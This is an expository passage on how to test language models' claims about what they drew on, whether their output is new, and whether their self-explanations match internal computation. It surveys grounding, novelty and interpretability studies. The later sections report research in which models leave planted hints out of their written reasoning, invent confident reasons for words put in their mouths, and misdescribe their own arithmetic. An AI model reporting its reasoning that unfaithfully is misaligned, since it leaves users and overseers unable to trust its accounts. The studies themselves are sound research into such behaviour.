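| A fresh explanation of rainbows | New | Familiar | True | True |
| An invented reference | New | Unfamiliar | True | False |
| A sentence from an old news report, reused for an event after training | Old | Unfamiliar | False | False |

Users who read that a model neither copies nor extrapolates probably hope for something like the explanation of rainbows. How easily a model can achieve this depends on the subject. A model that keeps to familiar facts is more likely to produce familiar sentences, as the higher overlap rates for expository writing suggest. Fiction leaves more room for new wording, but it is less clear what staying close to what the model knows would mean for a story. A story about a lighthouse keeper who befriends a whale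 might resemble thousands of others in its plot but none of them in its details.

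## Checking a model's claim to stay close to what it was trained on

Users can judge a model's claim to stay close to its training data without first deciding how to measure closeness. They can separately test whether the model took an answer from the document they supplied, whether the answer reports established knowledge, and whether the model handles that kind of task well.

### "I used only the document you gave me"

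The tester splits the answer into single statements and looks for each one in the document. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot study with three-part questions. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether an average of 70 percent is enough. The reference material often covered only one or two of the parts. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90 percent. When Mohammadi added a short instruction to answer only from the material and admit any gaps, the rates fell to 0 percent for Claude and 6 percent for Llama.

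The claim is therefore much more believable if the prompt contained such an instruction. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For instance, according to the material, most programmes require a score of 6.5, but the model answered that the score needed is 6.5. These errors are easy to miss. Mohammadi used a language model as the judge, and with a stronger model in that role, the share of covered parts with an added or overstated claim rose from 2 to 17 percent for Claude and from 8 to 19 percent for Llama. The figures are rough because there were only 30 cases, all by one author, but they are a good reason to check words like "most" and "may" as carefully as names and numbers.

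The model may have answered from memory even if the document supports every statement in its answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test for this by editing the document. For example, if the document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the model repeats this, the tester changes 1932 to 1935 throughout and asks again. The model used the document if it now answers 1935, and relied on memory if it still answers 1932. The tester has to edit the titles too, because leaving them unchanged roughly doubled the measured reliance on memory.

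In six open models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from memory. The share was 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 13.3 percent for the largest. Citations did not help to identify these claims, because the four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the document.

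Qwen2.5-7B fell back on memory more often when the edit was larger, in 4.6 percent of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that would otherwise have relied on the document may reject an absurd date, so small edits make a fairer test. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false date, gave the date it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. That answer is helpful, but it would be false for the model to claim that it had used only the document.

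Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that score how well a passage supports a statement, which is the usual way to check citations. Using the scores to tell whether a statement came from the model's memory or from the document worked no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was higher for statements from memory, even though the edited passages contradicted them. A careful human reader would have spotted the wrong dates, but in ordinary use the document is unedited and usually agrees with the model's memory. When they agree, no reader could tell from the answer which one the model had used.

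### "I say only what is established"

To check this claim, the tester compares each statement with the literature and marks it as supported, contradicted or undecided. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. In a random sample, 68.4 percent of the claims were true, about 1 percent were contradicted by the evidence, and 30.5 percent could not be settled either way. Almost all of the claims would therefore pass a check that looks only for errors, but almost a third would fail if "established" means that a source supports the statement. Some of the undecided claims may be true but obscure, and others may be invented.

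Questions that nobody has studied are a harder test, because the correct answer is that nothing has been established. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, put real terms into a fixed question template and sorted the resulting 83 questions into nonsense, far-fetched and plausible ones by how often their terms appear together in published papers. As far as searches could establish, all of the questions were open. The models implied that earlier research had at least partly covered the question in 1 percent of their answers to nonsense questions, 7 percent of their answers to far-fetched ones and 19 percent of their answers to plausible ones. When asked separately for a yes or no, they classified 98 to 100 percent of the questions as unstudied.

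A model can extend a result about one question to a similar one and wrongly imply that the new question has already been studied. The user then reads the answer as a report of existing findings. In one of Zyskind's examples, the question was whether a language model can predict from a handful of someone's past decisions which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. The more closely a new question resembles existing work, the easier this mistake is to make and the harder it is for a reader to notice.

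Zyskind found the same problem with 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. When asked separately, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that 98 percent of them were unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. In another test, Zyskind gave the models four related papers for each open question. Replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic reduced the share of hedged answers from 61 to 33 percent.

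"Partly studied" can be a fair description when closely related work exists, and Zyskind relied on AI models to label the answers. But on the conference questions, the models also described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question 43 times. An independent check, also by an AI model, found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the original models rejected 31 of those 34.

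Users can similarly ask for a yes-or-no judgement in a new conversation, then open each cited paper and compare its task, method, outcome and study design with those in the question. If any of these differ, the model's answer goes beyond what the paper established.

### "I handle only familiar kinds of task"

This claim can mean that the model declines unfamiliar tasks or that it fails at them. A tester can check both meanings by taking a task the model does well, altering it step by step, and recording at each step whether the model attempts it and whether it succeeds. A plot of accuracy against the size of the alteration shows where performance falls and whether it falls gradually or suddenly.

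A test of such a claim works best when it changes one thing at a time, because a model could cope with one kind of change but not another. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), for example, separates problems that need more steps than those in training from problems that put the same steps in a different story.

Experiments with controlled training data have produced opposite results. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models with 8 and 14 billion weights were trained on problems with two reasoning steps. They solved every two-step problem but failed almost completely on problems with other numbers of steps. When noise was added instead, accuracy fell smoothly from 100 percent with no noise to nearly zero at 30 percent noise. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), by contrast, a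 model trained on problems of at most four steps generalised to problems of up to eleven. The point at which accuracy falls thus depends on the model and its training data, so a tester can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

Commercial models' training data are secret, so testers need a public stand-in for how familiar a model is with the material. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used the number of public code repositories in each programming language. They gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in esoteric ones, which people design as puzzles or jokes. The table gives the best score any model achieved with any prompting method.

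| Language | Repositories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models did far worse in the esoteric languages than in ordinary ones, solving only problems from the easiest of four levels. Among the esoteric languages, however, accuracy does not consistently rise with the number of repositories. Befunge-98 has the best score but fewer repositories than Whitespace. Some of these languages are more awkward to use than others (in Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning), so difficulty rather than unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. The models attempted the tasks rather than declining them, but in the three languages with the lowest scores, most of GPT-5.4's programs failed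 before they could run.

The result also depends on the tools available. In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files and run commands while they worked on problems in four of the esoteric languages. According to the blog post *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 percent and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3 percent. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program. A model that writes Python to generate Brainfuck has turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so its success doesn't show that it can write Brainfuck unaided. But it would be wrong to tell a user that it couldn't supply a working Brainfuck program.

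Another way to make a task unfamiliar is to disguise it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and made a disguised copy of each by replacing every name with a random string. The copies kept the originals' structure and solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the original tasks and 231 of the disguised ones. GPT-5's score fell from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93.

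Random names disguise a task only if the model doesn't recognise it anyway. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini's written reasoning that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task. On the four kinds it never recognised, it still solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with meaningful ones. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

### Extrapolation guided by context

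Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that models handle new tasks by extrapolating from priors, the patterns they learned in training, and that the prompt determines which priors they use. For example, a model that is given "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20" and asked to complete "8 + 3 =" will answer 12. It learned addition in training, and the examples direct it to a variant that adds one to the sum.

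They take this as evidence that models are not "stochastic parrots" that merely produce the most likely next word, since 8 + 3 is normally followed by 11. The example refutes the idea that models only repeat common strings. But after those two sums, 12 may well be the most likely continuation, so a model can adapt to a new rule while only predicting likely text.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use "extrapolation" to mean estimating values beyond the known data from relationships within it, not being outside the convex hull. On their account, models extrapolate whenever they do more than recite, so "I avoid extrapolating" would be false of nearly every useful answer. They also propose that models can explain, classify and follow a pattern that a user demonstrates, but cannot work out for themselves how to apply what they know to a new kind of case.

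Altered tasks were the strongest evidence for this limit. GPT-4 solved 35.6 percent of a set of simple block-stacking problems when it reasoned in writing. In Mystery Blocksworld, a version in which researchers replaced the familiar terms, it solved none without an example and 2 percent with one. Tests in the esoteric languages also support the limit, since three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The workshop abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training. If so, they would help little with a language that is rare in the training data.

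The best evidence against the limit comes from newer models on the same kind of planning task. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97 percent of the problems in four planning tests, including Mystery Blocksworld. Those tests were public, so the model may have trained on them. This is less of a concern for the results of Corrêa and colleagues, who generated new tasks and took the examples in their prompts from other kinds of task. They found that Gemini's performance hardly dropped on the disguised tasks it did not recognise.

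A defender could reply that Gemini had learned general planning patterns in training and extrapolated from them. This is probably true, but if every success counts as extrapolation from some prior, no result could contradict the theory. But Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that for a result to count as evidence of more advanced reasoning, the tester must be able to rule out both memory and guidance from the prompt. The unrecognised planning tasks come close to this standard, though nobody outside Google can check what Gemini's training data contained.

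The general part of the view is well supported, since every model that solved any of the planning tasks solved fewer when the names were random. The proposed limit looks doubtful for the strongest models, and a collapse in accuracy would not prove that the limit exists. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy fell from 54.4 to 3.5 percent on puzzles from outside its training benchmark, but cautions that right and wrong answers alone cannot reveal the internal computation.

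### "I can only recombine my training data"

A model may also understate its abilities. The modest-sounding statement "I can only recombine my training data" sets a limit on what the model can produce, so a single output beyond that limit refutes it.

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts believed it.

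In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics. Its training data could not have contained the disproof, because nobody had found one.

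The obvious reply is that the proof combines known techniques. Much of what nine mathematicians found in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from richer systems called number fields. It needed many numbers of absolute value 1, and it obtained them in a way that resembles a method by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. It also needed an infinite sequence of suitable fields, which number theorists already knew how to construct and had used in work on codes and sphere packing.

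The new step was to let the degree of the field, roughly its number of dimensions, grow without limit. Sawin explains that mathematicians had little reason to try this, because the natural generalisation of Erdős's method gives only his old bound for any fixed field, with no sign that larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

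Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the disproof, these might include "look for a counterexample" and "try number fields of increasing degree". Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which largely settled a related Erdős problem. Arul Shankar takes the disproof as evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas". The two views are compatible, since a proof can require few hints and still contain an idea that everyone who worked on the problem had missed.

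Whether "recombine" is accurate depends on what the model is said to recombine. If the claim means that every result in the output already exists in the training data, the disproof is a counterexample. If it means that the output consists of familiar words and symbols, it is true but uninformative, since the same is true of every human author. The claim is more defensible if it is about techniques, because this proof consists mainly of methods from the literature, and even its new step had precedents in other fields. But much human mathematics also combines known methods, and one such proof can't show that the model is capable of nothing else.

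A new combination can also add to what people know. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Thomas Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues later used similar techniques to solve another open problem, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal and was surprised by the result.

The disproof refutes the claim only for the model that produced it. The claim might be true of a much weaker assistant, though a strong one might underestimate its abilities. The disproof also doesn't support the opposite claim, "I worked this out without relying on anyone's ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper fails to cite closely related earlier work. If a human had written the paper, this would suggest an independent discovery, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of that work. Outsiders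 cannot fully trace which ideas the model drew on, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of its reasoning.

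## Comparing a model's stated method with its internal computation

Researchers with access to a model's weights can sometimes trace how it reached an answer and compare that with the model's own explanation. The best-known comparison comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

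The researchers found that the model had used a different method, which combined two paths through the network. One path used the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other used only their last digits. It contained a component that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Neither path could have determined the answer alone, but together they could, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For example, the only one from 88 to 97 is 95. The researchers found no step in which the model carried a one.

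### Tracing a sum through the network

Individual activations are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the calculations of parts of Claude. This network has far more units than the parts it replaces, but only a few are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest connections as a diagram.

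To find out what the arithmetic features do, researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature for the approximate size of the sum appears as a diagonal band. A feature for "6 plus 9" appears as evenly spaced dots, because it is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, as in 16 + 9 and 36 + 59.

The diagram describes the second network, which only approximates Claude. The researchers therefore tested their diagrams by suppressing features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changed as predicted. The method leaves part of the computation unexplained, and they estimate that it gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

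The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. In pretraining, it had to predict the right digits, and it could use any internal method that produced them. It also had to predict how people explain sums, and people write about carrying. Nothing in this training rewards the model for explaining the method it actually uses.

The model's account was partly right, since the digits 6 and 9 matter in both versions. The researchers may also have missed a path in the network. The question "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, which the school method provides. If a model instead works through a sum in writing, and writes down the carried one before using it, its claim to have carried is true of the written calculation, whatever happens inside the network at each token.

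The same research shows that a plausible account of writing can be right. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, candidates for the last word of the second line, such as "rabbit", were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". If the model had told a user that it picks a rhyme first and then writes towards it, it would have been right about this couplet. A poet might give the same account, so a reader could not have told from the wording that this explanation was accurate and the one about carrying was not.

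### Planting a hint

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence of the model's method than an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect the answer, but it may leave out something that influenced the result. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tests for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt.

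The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say A, then asks it again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and an honest account of the method would mention it. The tester checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so the researchers also estimated how many switches to C would have happened by chance and corrected for them.

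Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for C with no mention of the professor. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Both models date from early 2025, and the rates apply only to them and to these hints, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would admit to using a hint. A tester could easily adapt the design to writing by putting a short article in the prompt, asking for an original piece on the same subject, and comparing the result with pieces written without the article. If phrases from the article appear only when it is in the prompt, the model's reasoning should include the article as their source. However,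 the test works only for influences that a tester can add and remove. Changing the prompt can't remove a passage that the model memorised in training, because the passage is stored in the weights.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers can check a model's report about an internal state only if they know what the state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, addresses this by creating the state through concept injection. This technique adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model to see whether the model reports the concept. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the technique to neurosurgery.

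Lindsey first needed a pattern for each concept. For "bread", he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations at one layer just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Suppose the layer had three activations instead of thousands, with values of 3, 1 and 4 for bread and averages of 1, 1 and 2 for other words. The pattern for bread would be 2, 0 and 2.

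Next he told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and do so in some trials but not others. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model processed the question and answered, he added the pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations. At a strength of 2, the three numbers in the example would rise by 4, 0 and 4.

Another model then graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written about bread, for example, could have inferred from its own words that something was wrong. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that this was odd.

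With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a model with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would also raise none about 5 percent of the time. Opus 4 performed about as well as Opus 4.1, and most of the other models did worse. Lindsey also tested models without post-training, and they succeeded no more often than their false alarms would explain.

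Most trials failed even under these favourable conditions. If the injection was weak, the model did not detect it, and if it was strong, the model produced garbled text or rambling text about the concept. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the output, even though the model reported no injected thought.

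The results also depended heavily on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20 percent of trials without an injection and 42 percent with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection showed any sign that the model had recognised the concept. The absence of false alarms was therefore specific to one prompt and can't be generalised to all the model's reports.

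Even a successful answer contains claims that nobody has checked. Opus 4.1, for example, described one injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as verified, and suspects that the rest may be embellishment. A user who reads a long description of a model's inner workings can't tell which parts, if any, have been verified.

### Words put in a model's mouth

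Lindsey's prefill experiment is closer to ordinary claims about writing because it concerns whether the model meant to produce a word. Developers who use a model through an API can often prefill its answer, which means writing the beginning themselves. In the transcript, the prefilled words look exactly like the model's own.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied that it was an accident, which was right in the sense that they had not chosen the word.

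That reply is weak evidence of introspection. "Bread" was unrelated to the sentence, so anyone reading the conversation could guess that something had gone wrong. A model could reach the same conclusion by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. It could also draw on the keys and values it stored while first reading the sentence, which may contain traces of the word it was about to produce. Both explanations predict the same answer, so the question alone can't distinguish between them.

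To separate the effects of the text from those of the model's activations, Lindsey changed only the activations. He repeated the conversation but injected "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word appeared. The model accepted the word as its own more often and made up reasons for having thought of bread. It withdrew one of these reasons as too strange but confidently defended another that was equally invented.

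He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, varying what he injected and when, and measured how often the model said the prefilled word was not its own. The table uses "bread" as the prefilled word.

| Injected concept | When Lindsey injected it | How often the model disowned "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Usually |
| Bread | While the model read the sentence | Less often |
| An unrelated word | While the model read the sentence | No comparable drop |
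| Bread | During the question about the accident | No comparable drop |

The comparison with an unrelated word shows that the model was not just confused by the disturbance to its activations. The last row shows that the concept "bread" has to be active before the word appears, not only when the question arrives. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten the sentence with text about bread.

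This result is the study's strongest evidence that a model's report about its own output can depend on something that isn't in the text. The model reached different verdicts on the same transcript because its earlier activations differed. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network, whereas models detected injected thoughts best when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models probably use different mechanisms for the two tasks. A model that does well on one may therefore do poorly on the other.

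The result gives less reason to think such reports are true, because in the most important trials the model claimed to have meant a word that Lindsey had chosen. The model seems to accept a word as intended if it matches the model's earlier activations, but a word can match activations that did not produce it. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study made a similar mistake when they said they had named Tide because it was famous, although memorising a word pair had made that answer more likely.

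The experiment also does not fully settle whether the model's answer draws on an earlier intention. The model might instead go back to the sentence and recompute what it would have said, but it would have to use the stored numbers that Lindsey altered, which now favour bread. Lindsey allows for this, describing a range of possibilities between recomputing the answer from the raw text and reading off a finished plan. Either way, the model is using information that a human reader of the transcript lacks, but only reading off a finished plan would resemble remembering what one was going to say.

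The test also used a single word that was absurd in its context. An editor would more often want to know about sentences that fit well, and the experiment does not measure how models judge those.

### Recognising its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, a follow-up study of longer texts, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked whether post-trained models treat text they have generated differently from text by other models. They began by measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities rather than by asking the models. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one token with a probability of .997 and a single alternative give about 0.02.

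Llama 3.1 70B had a typical entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 1.74 nats is about as uncertain as a choice between six equally likely tokens. These texts differ in more than who wrote them, since chat answers are a more predictable kind of writing. A better comparison used five models that had all answered the same 20 prompts. Each model was given all the answers and had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's prose were just blander than the others', all five models should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

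The effect was close to zero in models with about two billion weights and largest, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats, in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3 32B, it was essentially absent after pretraining and appeared during post-training. G. and Lindsey interpret this as recognition, but it is recognition only in a limited sense, because a model may be more confident when it continues its own text without being able to say whose text it is.

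They therefore also asked Llama 3.1 70B for an explicit verdict. They gave the model open requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and sometimes prefilled the start of its answer with words such as "Haggis is". The system prompt told the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between .56 and .99.

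Then, much as Lindsey had done, they replaced the numbers stored for the open request (its keys and values) with those from a matching specific request, which asked the model to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below .01 in four areas and to .16 in the fifth. If the model had freely chosen another food, giving it the stored numbers from the haggis request could also make it falsely report a prefill. This happened in all eight areas they tried, though not always at the same point in the answer.

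G. and Lindsey take this to mean that the model stores an intention while it reads the request and later compares the answer with it. A simpler interpretation is that, because the keys and values for "Describe haggis" also contain the request, a model that draws on them may process the conversation as if the user had asked for haggis. An answer about pizza would then look wrong even without a stored intention. The verdicts before the swap are harder to explain this way, since haggis is a valid answer to a request for a food, though an outside reader might also find it a surprising choice.

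The swap still changed the verdict when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess that answer. Whichever interpretation is right, this means the model worked out its verdict when it had to give one, rather than deciding while writing and reporting the result later. The verdict also did not depend on the internal signal for surprising tokens that partly controls the model's confidence. The way a model reacts to a text as its own may therefore differ from the way it reports on the text's authorship.

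G. and Lindsey ran some of these tests only on Llama 3.1 70B, with simple prompts, and their comparisons used models well behind the best of 2026. They did not test conversations in which a model's writing alternates with long documents and search results, though many people now use assistants this way.

### Does detecting an injection amount to introspection?

Researchers agree that an injected concept can change what a model reports about itself, but they disagree about what the model has detected and whether detecting it should be called introspection. The results below come from similar experiments that define success differently.

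| Study | Model | What counted | With injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detects the injection and names the concept | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | Reports an injection | 3.6 to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Reports an injection | 4.3 to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 trials |
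| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Probability of "yes", without a document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Probability of "yes", with a document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The last two rows come from the experiment that provides the strongest evidence for a hidden ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fixed the wording of the first part of a conversation and injected a concept only while the model processed that part. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The text contained no sign of the injection, so any trace had to be in the stored keys and values. With a plain question, the injection hardly affected the answer. When the researchers added a document explaining how models can access earlier computations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent, while false alarms stayed below 1 percent.

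The other conditions make it doubtful that accurate information about introspection helps a model to introspect. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as the correct description. Without any document, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" yielded 68 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same question did best, at 84 percent, with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document on introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Prompts can clearly bring out a signal that a plain question misses, but nobody can reliably predict which prompts will do so.

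Injection may simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists this among the known problems with yes-or-no detection tests. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer is no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost none on plain questions of fact, but the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

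Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that more closely resembled the question about injected thoughts. They asked Qwen3 whether it now felt as though it had hands, and with one combination of layer and strength, it answered yes 29 percent of the time under injection. It also agreed in 16.3 percent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself, which suggests a bias towards yes in this kind of conversation. At some other layers, it reported injections in itself more often than it answered yes to any of the control questions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore accept that the models detect something.

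The models do not seem to detect which concept was injected. When Qwen3 reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 74.8 percent of cases. Apple was also the most common wrong guess for Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3 percent. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "wheat" for "bread".

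Models may name the right concept simply because injecting a concept makes them more likely to mention it, whether or not they have recognised anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if they had injected at a middle or late layer. Correct names also came later in the answers than wrong ones, sometimes after about 40 words, possibly because the continuing injection took time to outweigh the model's tendency to guess "apple".

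Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found contrary evidence when they gave their model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89 percent of cases, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Random noise could not produce this pattern. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a leftover trace of the injection might favour the right item on a list without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Their objection seems fair, but their explanation still requires that the stored numbers contain information about the concept and that this information can reach the answer.

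Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, test separately whether a model can detect an injected concept and whether it can name it. To test naming, they make the model begin its answer as if it had detected an injection, so that it has to name a concept. They count a model as introspectively aware only if it reports injections more often when there is one than when there isn't. The model detected 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32 percent of trials. A simple formula based on the injected patterns accounted for 44.4 percent of the variation in detection rates. Detection therefore depends a good deal on which pattern the researchers choose, and a single average can hide this.

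Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may detect that something is unusual without detecting anything about its own activations as such. Lindsey's trials can't distinguish the two, because the situation is unusual exactly when he has injected a concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection, in which the prompt began with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, also reported injected thoughts in many of the new trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell these trials from those with an injected concept.

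Requiring a model to identify where its internal states came from may be too demanding. Someone with a tune in their head may not know whether they heard it in a shop or thought of it themselves, but they are right that the tune is there. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their origin, and they do not conclude that models can't introspect. They argue that a much simpler mechanism would pass the same test. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections, but few people would call that self-knowledge.

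Singh and colleagues also re-examined an older type of test that doesn't involve injection but is meant to show whether models have access to their internal states. Researchers label sentences according to the model's own activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that received only the initial numerical codes for the words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the models. In one version with three possible labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a classifier that knew only two of the words involved. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the score from always choosing the most common label. These tests therefore don't support claims of privileged access. Injection tests can provide better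 evidence, because a reader of the prompt can't tell whether an injection has taken place.

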